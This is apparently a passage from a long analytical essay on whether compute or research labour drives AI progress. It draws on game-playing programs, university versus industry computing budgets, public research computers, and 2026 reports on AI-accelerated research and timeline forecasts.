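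All of this assumes that "university budgets" means a few people with a few GPUs each. The group behind MoGo had a national supercomputer for its 2008 match. If a public funder had offered a Go project similar access in 2015, along with salaries for ten engineers, that could have removed much of the delay.

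## Does lack of money hold universities back elsewhere?

Lack of money holds universities back when a result depends on one very large training run, as it did for the best StarCraft and Dota programs and does for today's leading language models. Money mattered much less in checkers and poker, where university programs were the first to reach the top level, often with the help of public supercomputers. Universities still invent some of the methods that companies scale up, but their share seems to be shrinking.

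### Who won at which game

A core-hour in the table is one processor core running for one hour.

| Program and game | Developer | Result | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, chess | Graduate students at Carnegie Mellon | Beat a grandmaster, 1988 | Custom chips, about 700,000 positions a second |
| Deep Blue, chess | IBM | Beat Garry Kasparov, 1997 | 480 chess chips, about 200 million positions a second |
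| Chinook, checkers | University of Alberta | World champion, 1994; game solved, 2007 | Dozens of computers over 18 years |
| Cepheus, two-player limit poker | University of Alberta | Game essentially solved, 2015 | 4,800 cores for 68 days, about 8 million core-hours |
| DeepStack, two-player no-limit poker | Alberta and two Prague universities | Beat professionals, late 2016 | Canadian research clusters for training, one gaming GPU in play |
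| Libratus, two-player no-limit poker | Carnegie Mellon | Beat four specialists, January 2017 | 15 to 25 million core-hours |
| Pluribus, six-player no-limit poker | Facebook and Carnegie Mellon | Beat professionals, June 2019 | 12,400 core-hours |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 | OpenAI | Beat the world champions, April 2019 | About 6.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II | DeepMind | Reached grandmaster level, 2019 | 384 of Google's AI chips for 44 days |

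Chess is the closest parallel to Go. Feng-hsiung Hsu and a few other graduate students built Deep Thought around chips Hsu had designed. IBM hired Hsu and his colleague Murray Campbell in 1989 and paid for eight more years of work, which turned Deep Thought into Deep Blue, a machine nearly 290 times as fast. If ordinary chips doubled in speed every 18 to 24 months, a project that relied on them alone would have taken 12 to 16 years to make the same gain, reaching Deep Blue's speed between 2000 and 2004.

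Later matches by other programs fit that estimate. Deep Fritz drew a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002, and Deep Junior drew one with Kasparov early in 2003, both on fairly ordinary multiprocessor computers. IBM's money therefore seems to have brought the result forward by about five years, much as DeepMind's did in Go. The estimate is rough, because small companies wrote Deep Fritz and Deep Junior, and both also gained from better software.

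In checkers, a university group could make up for a lack of money by taking longer. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at Alberta began work on the program Chinook in 1989 and won the world title five years later, when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness. The group later proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, few enough for a university to work through those needed for the proof in 18 years.

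Poker is the best evidence against the funding claim, because two university teams beat professionals at the same difficult game within weeks of each other. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against their program in November and December 2016. Only 11 players finished the agreed 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown's Libratus won its match at a Pittsburgh casino the following January. Libratus faced specialists in two-player poker, so the results don't show which program was stronger.

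Libratus needed far more hardware than a university department normally owns. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros* credits the win partly to Bridges, a computer at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. Carnegie Mellon gives about 15 million core-hours for working out the strategy, while Communications of the ACM gives about 25 million, including live play and the program's nightly revisions. If a core-hour costs one to five cents, 15 million cost $150,000 to $750,000. Sandholm and Brown did not have to pay that, because, as Carnegie Mellon reported during the match, they got the time through a peer-reviewed allocation from XSEDE, a network of research supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF).

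Two years later, training cost far less. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn’t Chess—Times Six* reports that Pluribus trained in eight days on 12,400 core-hours, about a 1,200th of what Libratus had used, even though it played against five opponents at once. At the same assumed prices, that is $124 to $620. Brown, by then also at Facebook, said he didn't think anybody had expected it to be so cheap. Any university could have afforded the training, though Facebook paid for the tournament.

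OpenAI Five is the opposite case. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) write in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the key ingredient was scaling existing methods to unprecedented levels. They trained one network for 180 days, spread over ten months, using up to 1,536 GPUs to update the weights and other machines to run the games. Even at their full advertised speed, four A100s, data-centre GPUs released a year after the match, would take about 620 days to do the same number of operations. Berner and colleagues add that other recent projects, including DeepMind's on StarCraft, matched or slightly exceeded their scale.

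Even OpenAI could not afford to experiment freely at this size. The team changed the program roughly every two weeks, and restarting training after each change would have cost too much. Instead, they developed "surgery", a set of techniques for carrying a trained network over into a modified design, and used it more than twenty times. They also left many details of the system untested because each experiment was expensive.

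Most of the methods OpenAI scaled had come from universities. The network was mainly an LSTM, a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, when both were academics. Researchers in Amsterdam and Toronto developed the optimiser, and a group at Berkeley worked out how to estimate which actions had led to success. OpenAI contributed the main learning algorithm, the engineering and the money.

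### What made poker affordable

Universities won at poker with the help of a theory that defined what to compute and practice games that took very little computation. The size of the game does not explain their success. According to Moravčík and colleagues, no-limit poker has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, not far from the 10¹⁷⁰ or so in Go.

The theory is counterfactual regret minimization, which researchers at Alberta introduced in 2007. A program plays against itself, and at each decision it calculates how much more it would have won on average with each of the other actions. The sum of these differences over many rounds is an action's "regret". In the next round, the program picks actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If folding has a regret of 0, calling 1 and raising 3, it never folds, calls a quarter of the time and raises three-quarters of the time. In a two-player game,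 the average of all these strategies approaches an equilibrium, which no opponent can beat in the long run.

Limit poker, where all bets have a fixed size, has just under 10¹⁴ decision points, and a large cluster can handle them all. No-limit poker is far too big for that, and the two teams got around the problem differently. Sandholm and Brown shrank the game by having Libratus treat similar hands as identical, such as a king-high and a queen-high flush (Carnegie Mellon University's example). Libratus then used Bridges to work out a finer strategy for the last rounds of each hand.

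DeepStack looked a few actions ahead from the current position and used neural networks to estimate what would happen after that, rather than storing a strategy for the whole game. The short lookahead and the small number of bet sizes it considered left about 10⁷ decision points, which one gaming GPU could solve in under five seconds. The team had trained the networks on about 11 million random poker situations that they had solved beforehand, using public computing in Canada.

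Moravčík and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a perfect opponent could win against their method if it considered every possible bet:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

- ε is the largest error in the neural network's estimates.
- T is the number of rounds of regret minimization before each action.
- k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game.

Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the second term but doesn't change the first, so a bigger computer can't make up for a poor network. A small team could see from the formula where its effort would help. The program that actually played considered only a few bet sizes to save time, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply to it.

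Dota has no comparable theory, and practice is expensive. A game takes about 45 minutes and 20,000 decisions, and the program receives some 16,000 numbers about the state of the game at each decision. A poker hand takes only a few decisions. Universities did well where a clever calculation could replace most of the practice, or where they could spread the work over many years, but badly where the only known method was to play an enormous number of long games.

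These cases are subject to a selection effect, because Chinook and the two-player poker programs faced little competition from large companies, which might otherwise have won sooner. IBM had worked on checkers earlier, when Arthur Samuel developed a well-known program there from about 1949 into the 1960s. The poker results show that university researchers could succeed with public computers, but not how many years more money would have saved.

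### Public money and the survival of neural networks

Governments have also influenced who could afford to stay in the field. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He concluded that it had not delivered what its advocates promised, partly because its methods failed on realistic problems, where the number of possibilities explodes. Britain then ended support for AI at all but a few universities.

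Neural networks had already lost much of their support after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about perceptrons in 1969, and they were not Lighthill's main target. But the cuts left fewer jobs for anyone with unfashionable ideas. Geoffrey Hinton, who did his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, could not find a suitable post in Britain and went to California, where he worked with David Rumelhart, his later co-author on the 1986 backpropagation paper. The cuts may therefore have moved this research more than they delayed it.

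By contrast, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets much of its money from governments, helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004 it started a neural computation programme, led by Hinton, whose members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The programme mainly paid for meetings and researchers' time, since nobody in the group needed a supercomputer. In 2012 Hinton's students trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards.

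It is hard to say how much later deep learning would have arrived without CIFAR, but Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland reached similar results on GPUs in 2010 and 2011 without belonging to the programme, which suggests a short delay. CIFAR's money probably had more effect on which researchers were ready when the hardware became good enough, and where they worked. Google bought the new company formed by AlexNet's three creators within months of their victory in the ImageNet competition.

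### The gap since 2012

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65 percent of these in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s.

The latest figures are more extreme. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them (91.6 percent), companies and universities together made five, and universities alone made one. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, and a model can qualify by being state of the art. If reaching the state of the art requires a huge training run, such a list will include few universities, even if academics are doing excellent work of other kinds.

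Money is only part of the reason for the gap. Besiroglu and colleagues also mention that large clusters need specialised engineers, while doctoral students usually work alone or in small teams. Academics also have wider interests, and many of their questions don't need much compute. Universities are not all in the same position, either. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the world's top 50 universities increased their presence after 2012, while lower-ranked universities fell behind.

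Companies have also hired many AI researchers. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding by Nur Ahmed and colleagues that 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. A public computer wouldn't raise university salaries, so universities could still lose researchers to companies even if they had all the chips they wanted.

Most published research needs little hardware, whether it comes from universities or companies. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, looked at papers from 2022 to 2024 on large general-purpose models. Academics led 4,851 of the papers and company researchers led 1,425. The median paper used four GPUs, and the number did not differ significantly between the two groups. This fits the CSET survey, in which academics and company researchers reported similar constraints. But only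 about a sixth of the papers gave the number of GPUs used, and the teams that train the largest models publish the least about them.

### What four GPUs can train

Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what computing resources they had. They typically had one to eight GPUs for days at a time, or for weeks at better-equipped institutions. About 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Only 17 percent trained language models or similar systems from scratch, and all of those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

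The group then measured how fast such hardware could train Pythia, a family of openly documented language models. The table shows the shortest training times in days.

| Parameters | 4 gaming GPUs (RTX 3090) | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

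Pythia's developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days, to train the model with a billion parameters. Khandelwal and colleagues needed 72 GPU-days. With default settings, their run would have taken 41 days on four A100s. They cut it to 18 days with better software, such as faster routines for the most common operations and memory-saving techniques. A university can therefore train more than many academics assume, if somebody there knows how to set up the training run.

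Training a frontier model is still far out of reach. Four A100s would need 15 years to train Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, even at their full advertised speed, which no real training run achieves. The largest models have since grown about fivefold per year.

Being limited to small models also affects what the field learns from large ones. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model from OpenAI that connects images with text. Researchers at first attributed its success largely to its training objective. Three years after the model's release, controlled experiments showed that the objective deserved less credit. If more groups had been able to run such experiments, the field might have corrected the mistake sooner.

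### Public computers for universities

The main American scheme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the NSF gives researchers access to computers, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 with partners such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Government Executive (2026) reports that it was due to expire in January 2026 and is now becoming a permanent part of the NSF's infrastructure.

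On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a new operations centre for the scheme with a partner in Texas. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the award is $35 million over five years and that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. The money will not buy any chips, because it covers operations and coordination and excludes research and new infrastructure, according to Grantexec's summary of the call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The new centre may make it easier to apply for computing time, but how much time is available depends on what agencies and companies contribute.

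Public budgets are also small compared with the leading companies' spending. In 2024 the NSF had about $9 billion for all the fields of science and engineering it supports, which is less than Josh You's estimate of Anthropic's spending on compute in a single quarter of 2026.

Some other countries have concentrated their money on a few large machines:

- **Switzerland.** Khandelwal and colleagues confirmed that Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 H100 GPUs.
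- **Britain.** The government's AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has more than 5,000 Nvidia chips and opened fully in 2025.
- **France.** The public computing organisation GENCI supported BigScience, an international group of researchers who trained a 176-billion-parameter language model in 2022.
- **China.** Besiroglu and colleagues describe the support that government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence receive as unrivalled, and note that Chinese research organisations account for many of the large models from outside industry.

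Universities with a national computer can train a large model, as the Swiss have done. In September 2025 the two federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eleven times as much as Chinchilla. But at fivefold growth per year, the largest training runs became about 250 times as big between Chinchilla and Apertus, so even this effort fell further behind them.

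### Where the methods come from

Even if universities can't train the largest models, they might still supply the ideas for them. Barnett (2025) tested something close to this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 methods used in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text, for two leading open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. He then estimated how much compute each method's inventors had used and labelled each method academic or industrial.

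Seven of the 36, or 19 percent, are academic. The last column gives the speed of the inventors' hardware in trillions of operations per second. One A100 performs about 310 trillion.

| Method | Year | Purpose | Hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Divides different jobs among parts of a GPU | 5 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into frequent pieces of words | 23 |
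| AdamW | 2017 | Adjusts the step size for each weight during training | 329 |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Rescales the numbers inside a network cheaply | 149 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Compares the words in a text with less use of slow memory | 2,540 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | Spreads one very long text over many chips | 400,000 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Saves the best text for the end of training | Unknown |

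Five of the seven methods needed no more than about eight A100s, which is what a well-equipped academic group has. These five are also important. Developers of both models used byte-pair encoding and AdamW, and Khandelwal and colleagues relied on FlashAttention to make their training runs affordable.

The transformer came from Google, but its inventors did not need Google's hardware. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight GPUs, with a combined speed of 85 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the GPUs would have finished in less than six days. A good university laboratory could have afforded that in 2017, so Google's advantage must have been something other than raw compute, perhaps its people, software or experience with translation. One of the eight authors was a University of Toronto student on an internship.

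Nineteen percent probably understates what universities contribute, because Barnett credits each method only to the paper that introduced it. The transformer, for example, is built around attention, a way for a network to weigh the relevance of different words, which Bengio's group in Montreal had introduced for translation in 2014. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) describes how neural methods that academics had proposed gradually replaced statistical ones in machine translation during the same period. Barnett also leaves out everything after pre-training, including direct preference optimization, a method from Stanford that Meta used to teach Llama 3 which answers people prefer.

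Other biases run in the opposite direction. Closed models may depend on methods known only inside the companies that built them. The reported compute also leaves out failed experiments, so the academic methods may have been less affordable than they look.

But universities account for a smaller share of the newer methods on Barnett's list. Four of the ten methods from before 2020 are academic, compared with only three of the 26 since then. Developers tend to use and cite their own work, which could explain part of the fall, but removing the five methods that DeepSeek developed itself still leaves only three out of 21. The numbers are small, and labelling each method as academic or not hides a lot of joint work, so the fall itself is more believable than its exact size.

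Barnett's list is a better guide than citations to who supplies AI developers' methods, because it measures what developers actually used. Citations seem to contradict the list. Stanford HAI found that academics wrote more of the 100 most-cited AI papers than companies did in every year from 2021 to 2024, and that industry's count fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Academic ideas may have become more influential, but companies have also become more secretive. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and researchers can't cite methods that companies keep secret. Academics also write most of the papers, so they write most of the citations.

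Universities can keep producing new methods only while useful experiments stay affordable. About half of the methods on Barnett's list would have been possible with eight H100s or fewer. But the speed of the hardware that inventors use has roughly doubled every year, while computing speed per dollar has grown by only about 30 percent a year. If these trends continue, the median new method in 2028 will need the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. That is a tenth of what the Swiss universities share, and over a hundred times what a typical academic group can use today.

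## What does the view imply for AI timelines and for research done now?

If hardware and data are nearly the only limits on AI, timelines depend on the growth of compute. The forecast is early if companies can keep buying much larger computers and late if they can't. The strongest recent evidence against this view is that Anthropic seems to have improved its models about twice as fast in 2026 as before, probably mostly because AI systems added research labour. The view also suggests that early work on a neglected research area achieves little. That is only partly true of neural networks, the best-known area to come back from neglect.

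### From causes to dates

Suppose a capability needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, since it is the product of the two. Reaching the capability would then take about 2.6 years (log 1,000 / log 15).

| Compute per year | Methods per year | Wait in years | What one has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
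| 5× | 3× | 2.6 | Recent growth continues, and scaling is enough |
| 5× | No gain | 4.3 | Good ideas run out, but money and chips don't |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.6 | Compute slows, and methods don't need it |
| 1.5× | 1.5× | 8.5 | Compute slows, and methods slow with it |

In this example, if methods stopped improving altogether while compute kept growing quickly, the capability would arrive only 1.7 years later. Slower compute growth would delay it by two years if methods kept improving at the same pace, but by six if they didn't. Whether methods can improve without more compute therefore changes the arrival date by about four years. In the anonymous researcher's account of the past, ideas follow hardware. If that pattern continues, the capability would arrive in 2.6 years if compute keeps growing quickly and in 8.5 if it slows.

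The figure of 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows the real one for AGI. A capability that needs a million times today's effective compute takes twice as long in every row, or 5 to 17 years. People who agree on all the growth rates can therefore still disagree by a decade about when AGI will arrive.

Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis implies the shortest timeline. Ilya Sutskever and Yann LeCun would probably reject the table, because they doubt that current methods lead to human-like intelligence at any scale. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a hundred times the scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, so he spoke of a new "age of research". For him and LeCun, the date depends on when somebody has the missing idea. If the chance of that is 10 percent a year, the cumulative chance reaches 50 percent after about six and a half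 years. Compute keeps growing in the meantime, so the hardware would probably be ready. A missing idea need not mean a long wait. In the same interview, Sutskever guessed that a system that learns as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

The philosopher Toby Ord expects the slowdown to come from compute. In essays since early 2025 he has argued that, under scaling laws, each further gain takes steeply more compute, and that reinforcement learning converts compute into ability even less efficiently than pre-training. Some recent gains may also be impossible to repeat. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 1 percent of its training compute to 50 percent increases its reinforcement learning compute 50-fold without a larger budget, but it can do this only once.

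### Can compute keep growing fivefold a year?

Training compute can probably keep growing fivefold a year for another year or so, but not for many years. Computing speed per dollar has improved by about 30 percent a year, so companies would have to spend nearly four times as much each year or train for longer. If the largest training run costs $1 billion now, that growth in spending would bring the cost to about $57 billion in three years and $220 billion in four. If spending stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would increase compute by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so the 1.5 in the table is not an extreme assumption.

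Physical limits seem to leave more room for growth than budgets do. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI studied electricity, chip production, data and the delays inside very large computing clusters. They estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4 used, would be feasible by 2030 if someone were willing to pay for it. To reach that size, training compute would have to grow a little over threefold a year from GPT-4's release to the end of the decade.

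In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander expects a worldwide compute bottleneck around 2028. He puts the chance of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. One of his reasons for a later date is that algorithmic progress may have depended on compute more than he expected. This possibility corresponds to the difference between 4.6 and 8.5 years in the table. Mother Jones also notes that the gains of the past few years came with huge infusions of money and computing power that may not continue.

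Counted from late 2026, even the shortest wait in the table ends in mid-2029. For the wait to be that short, fivefold growth would have to continue for about a year after Alexander's bottleneck begins.

### Much more labour, the same computers

If hardware is nearly the only limit, adding researchers should speed up AI progress very little. In March 2024 the research organisation Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced every member of staff. Their company would then have 900 times as much research labour, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate (with enough extra to run the copies).

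Most of the five said the time it takes to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said it already is, because experiments are queueing for machines, a problem researchers call a compute bottleneck. Yet according to Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), they thought overall progress might still be 2 to 20 times as fast. The copies could remove subtle bugs, stop hopeless runs early and choose better experiments. The interviewees disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought that good researchers already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so choosing better might help a great deal.

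The range of 2 to 20 gives a rough measure of how much labour matters. If the speed of progress grows as a fixed power of the amount of labour, a 2-fold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a power of about 0.10, and a 20-fold speed-up implies about 0.44. Doubling the number of researchers would then speed up progress by 7 to 36 percent. The figure would be 0 percent if hardware were the only limit and 100 percent if labour were. Similarly, the median participant in the 2022 AI Impacts survey thought that half as many researchers would have meant a quarter less progress, which corresponds to a power of 0.42.

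Forethought found its five interviewees through its own contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fast progress. They were also describing copies of human researchers, whereas real AI systems have uneven skills.

For *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers and engineers. All of them expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on writing and debugging code rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results. They disagreed widely about how large the effect would be. Two thought that within five years AI agents would carry out experiments from a plain description, which might automate half or more of their work. One called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit. Some also pointed out that agents running their own experiments could need a lot of compute.

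After only two years, the optimists look closer to the truth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates that its agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The eight have also been mostly right about ideas so far. Researchers at OpenAI still credit people with most of the core ideas behind its latest models, although some who work on pre-training say they developed ideas together with the company's coding agent.

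### Twice the pace at Anthropic

From August to October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They examined internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI, and interviewed about fifteen people. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

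The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

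If the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its pace means that effective compute grows 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold. Compute itself still contributes only a factor of 5, so methods (including better data) have to contribute a factor of 45 instead of 3. On a logarithmic scale, methods would be improving three and a half times as fast as before. The 1,000-fold gap in the example would close in 1.3 years.

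The 1.9 estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said that lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

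In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

The more serious problem is that outsiders can't check the report. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, writing that revealing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR takes no money from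 AI companies, but its access depends on their cooperation, and one co-author of the report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

### A superhuman AI researcher in 2027?

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 1.74). They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August the most bullish of them gave even odds of this before 2029. Based on several methods, all of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately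 slow down.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose good research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in the speed-up that each index point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
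| Trend in staff's own estimates of their productivity | Mid-2028 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. All of them draw on the same recent stretch of progress, and several use Anthropic's data or METR's estimate of it. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just failed a test. In August, even in its most aggressive version, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4 percent. The forecasters then kept the unlikely runs that matched this speed-up and took the date from those. This is a legitimate way to use new evidence if only the model's settings were wrong. But if the model was wrong about how AI labour affects progress, the runs they kept may be wrong about the following year too. Lifland and colleagues call their own search for the mistake highly preliminary. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026,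 the dates became later.

Critics mostly dispute the underlying evidence. Mother Jones reports that one sceptic wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate needs far more and far better evidence. Gains are also harder to find in data on real-world use than in simulated tests.

OpenAI's figures are much less dramatic. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index shows 16.4 points of progress a year since August 2025. That is 17 percent more than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the periods and versions of the index differ. OpenAI's agents did half a working day of work per researcher per day in May 2026 and 5.7 working days in October, so much of that labour came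 too late to have much effect on an average that starts in August 2025. Even so, if OpenAI's and Anthropic's indexes measured the same thing, one would have to explain why AI labour seems to have contributed so much more at Anthropic.

Anthropic's index and Epoch's may not measure the same thing. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd had no clear explanation for the gap between them, but his best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding matters more for AI research.

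Progress had also sped up before AI agents were doing much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. People developed the new training method behind those models. A reader can't tell from a steeper trend in 2026 alone how much of the acceleration comes from AI labour and how much from companies still learning to use reasoning.

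### Was labour a limit after all?

If METR is right, labour was a major limit on progress at Anthropic in 2026, alongside hardware and data. Training compute grew no faster than before, yet progress doubled when the company had much more labour. Even if the gain came from better data, which would fit the anonymous researcher's view, AI labour would have produced much of that data.

A better defence is that AI labour runs on chips. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the company's list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. Compute now supplies researchers as well as experiments, so a shortage of labour has partly become a shortage of hardware. The anonymous researcher could fairly cite this as evidence that hardware is important. But it's a different claim from the one in 2017, when no amount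 of hardware could do a researcher's work because the methods for building such agents didn't exist.

The doubling is also compatible with a serious compute bottleneck. If Anthropic's staff had 12 times as much effective labour, the powers of 0.10 and 0.44 from Forethought's interviews imply a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3, which matches METR's range. The match is partly luck, since the 12 comes from polls that METR distrusts and METR's range includes causes other than AI. Still, people who called compute the main bottleneck in 2024 had no reason to be surprised by a doubling, because gaining only twice the speed from 12 times the labour is what we would expect if something other than labour were the bottleneck.

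OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 30 percent of the team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its people. If those two losses would hurt equally, a given percentage cut in compute matters about 1.4 times as much as the same cut in staff. That makes compute more important than people, as the anonymous researcher said, but by a much smaller margin than "almost entirely" suggests. The respondents were considering one team over three months, and losing colleagues may hurt a team less when it has agents.

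None of this settles what happens with 900 times the labour. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in the conclusion. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI was more cautious and expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of how much code researchers write and how many experiments they run. Alexander thinks nobody knows how progress behaves when talent far exceeds compute, and says it could "fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical".

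### Do neglected areas catch up?

The anonymous researcher saw little point in differential technology development, because neglected areas would catch up anyway as hardware improved. But even if they do, it may be too late. Kaufman noted that a differential approach helps less the more work remains before AGI. In this section's opening example, an area that needs four years to catch up is ready long before a capability 8.5 years away, but not before one 2.6 years away. Someone who thinks hardware drives progress and expects it to keep growing quickly therefore has less reason to wait for neglected areas to catch up on their own.

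Neural networks did catch up quickly. AlexNet won only five years after Nvidia released CUDA, the 2007 software that made its graphics chips much easier to program for work other than graphics. But Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Schmidhuber and others had kept working on neural networks when few people wanted them, and they had students who knew how to train them. Without that group, neural networks would have started catching up later or taken longer to do so, though nobody can say by how much. Researchers also missed some easy results for a long time, as Karpathy's rerun of the 1989 digit reader showed.

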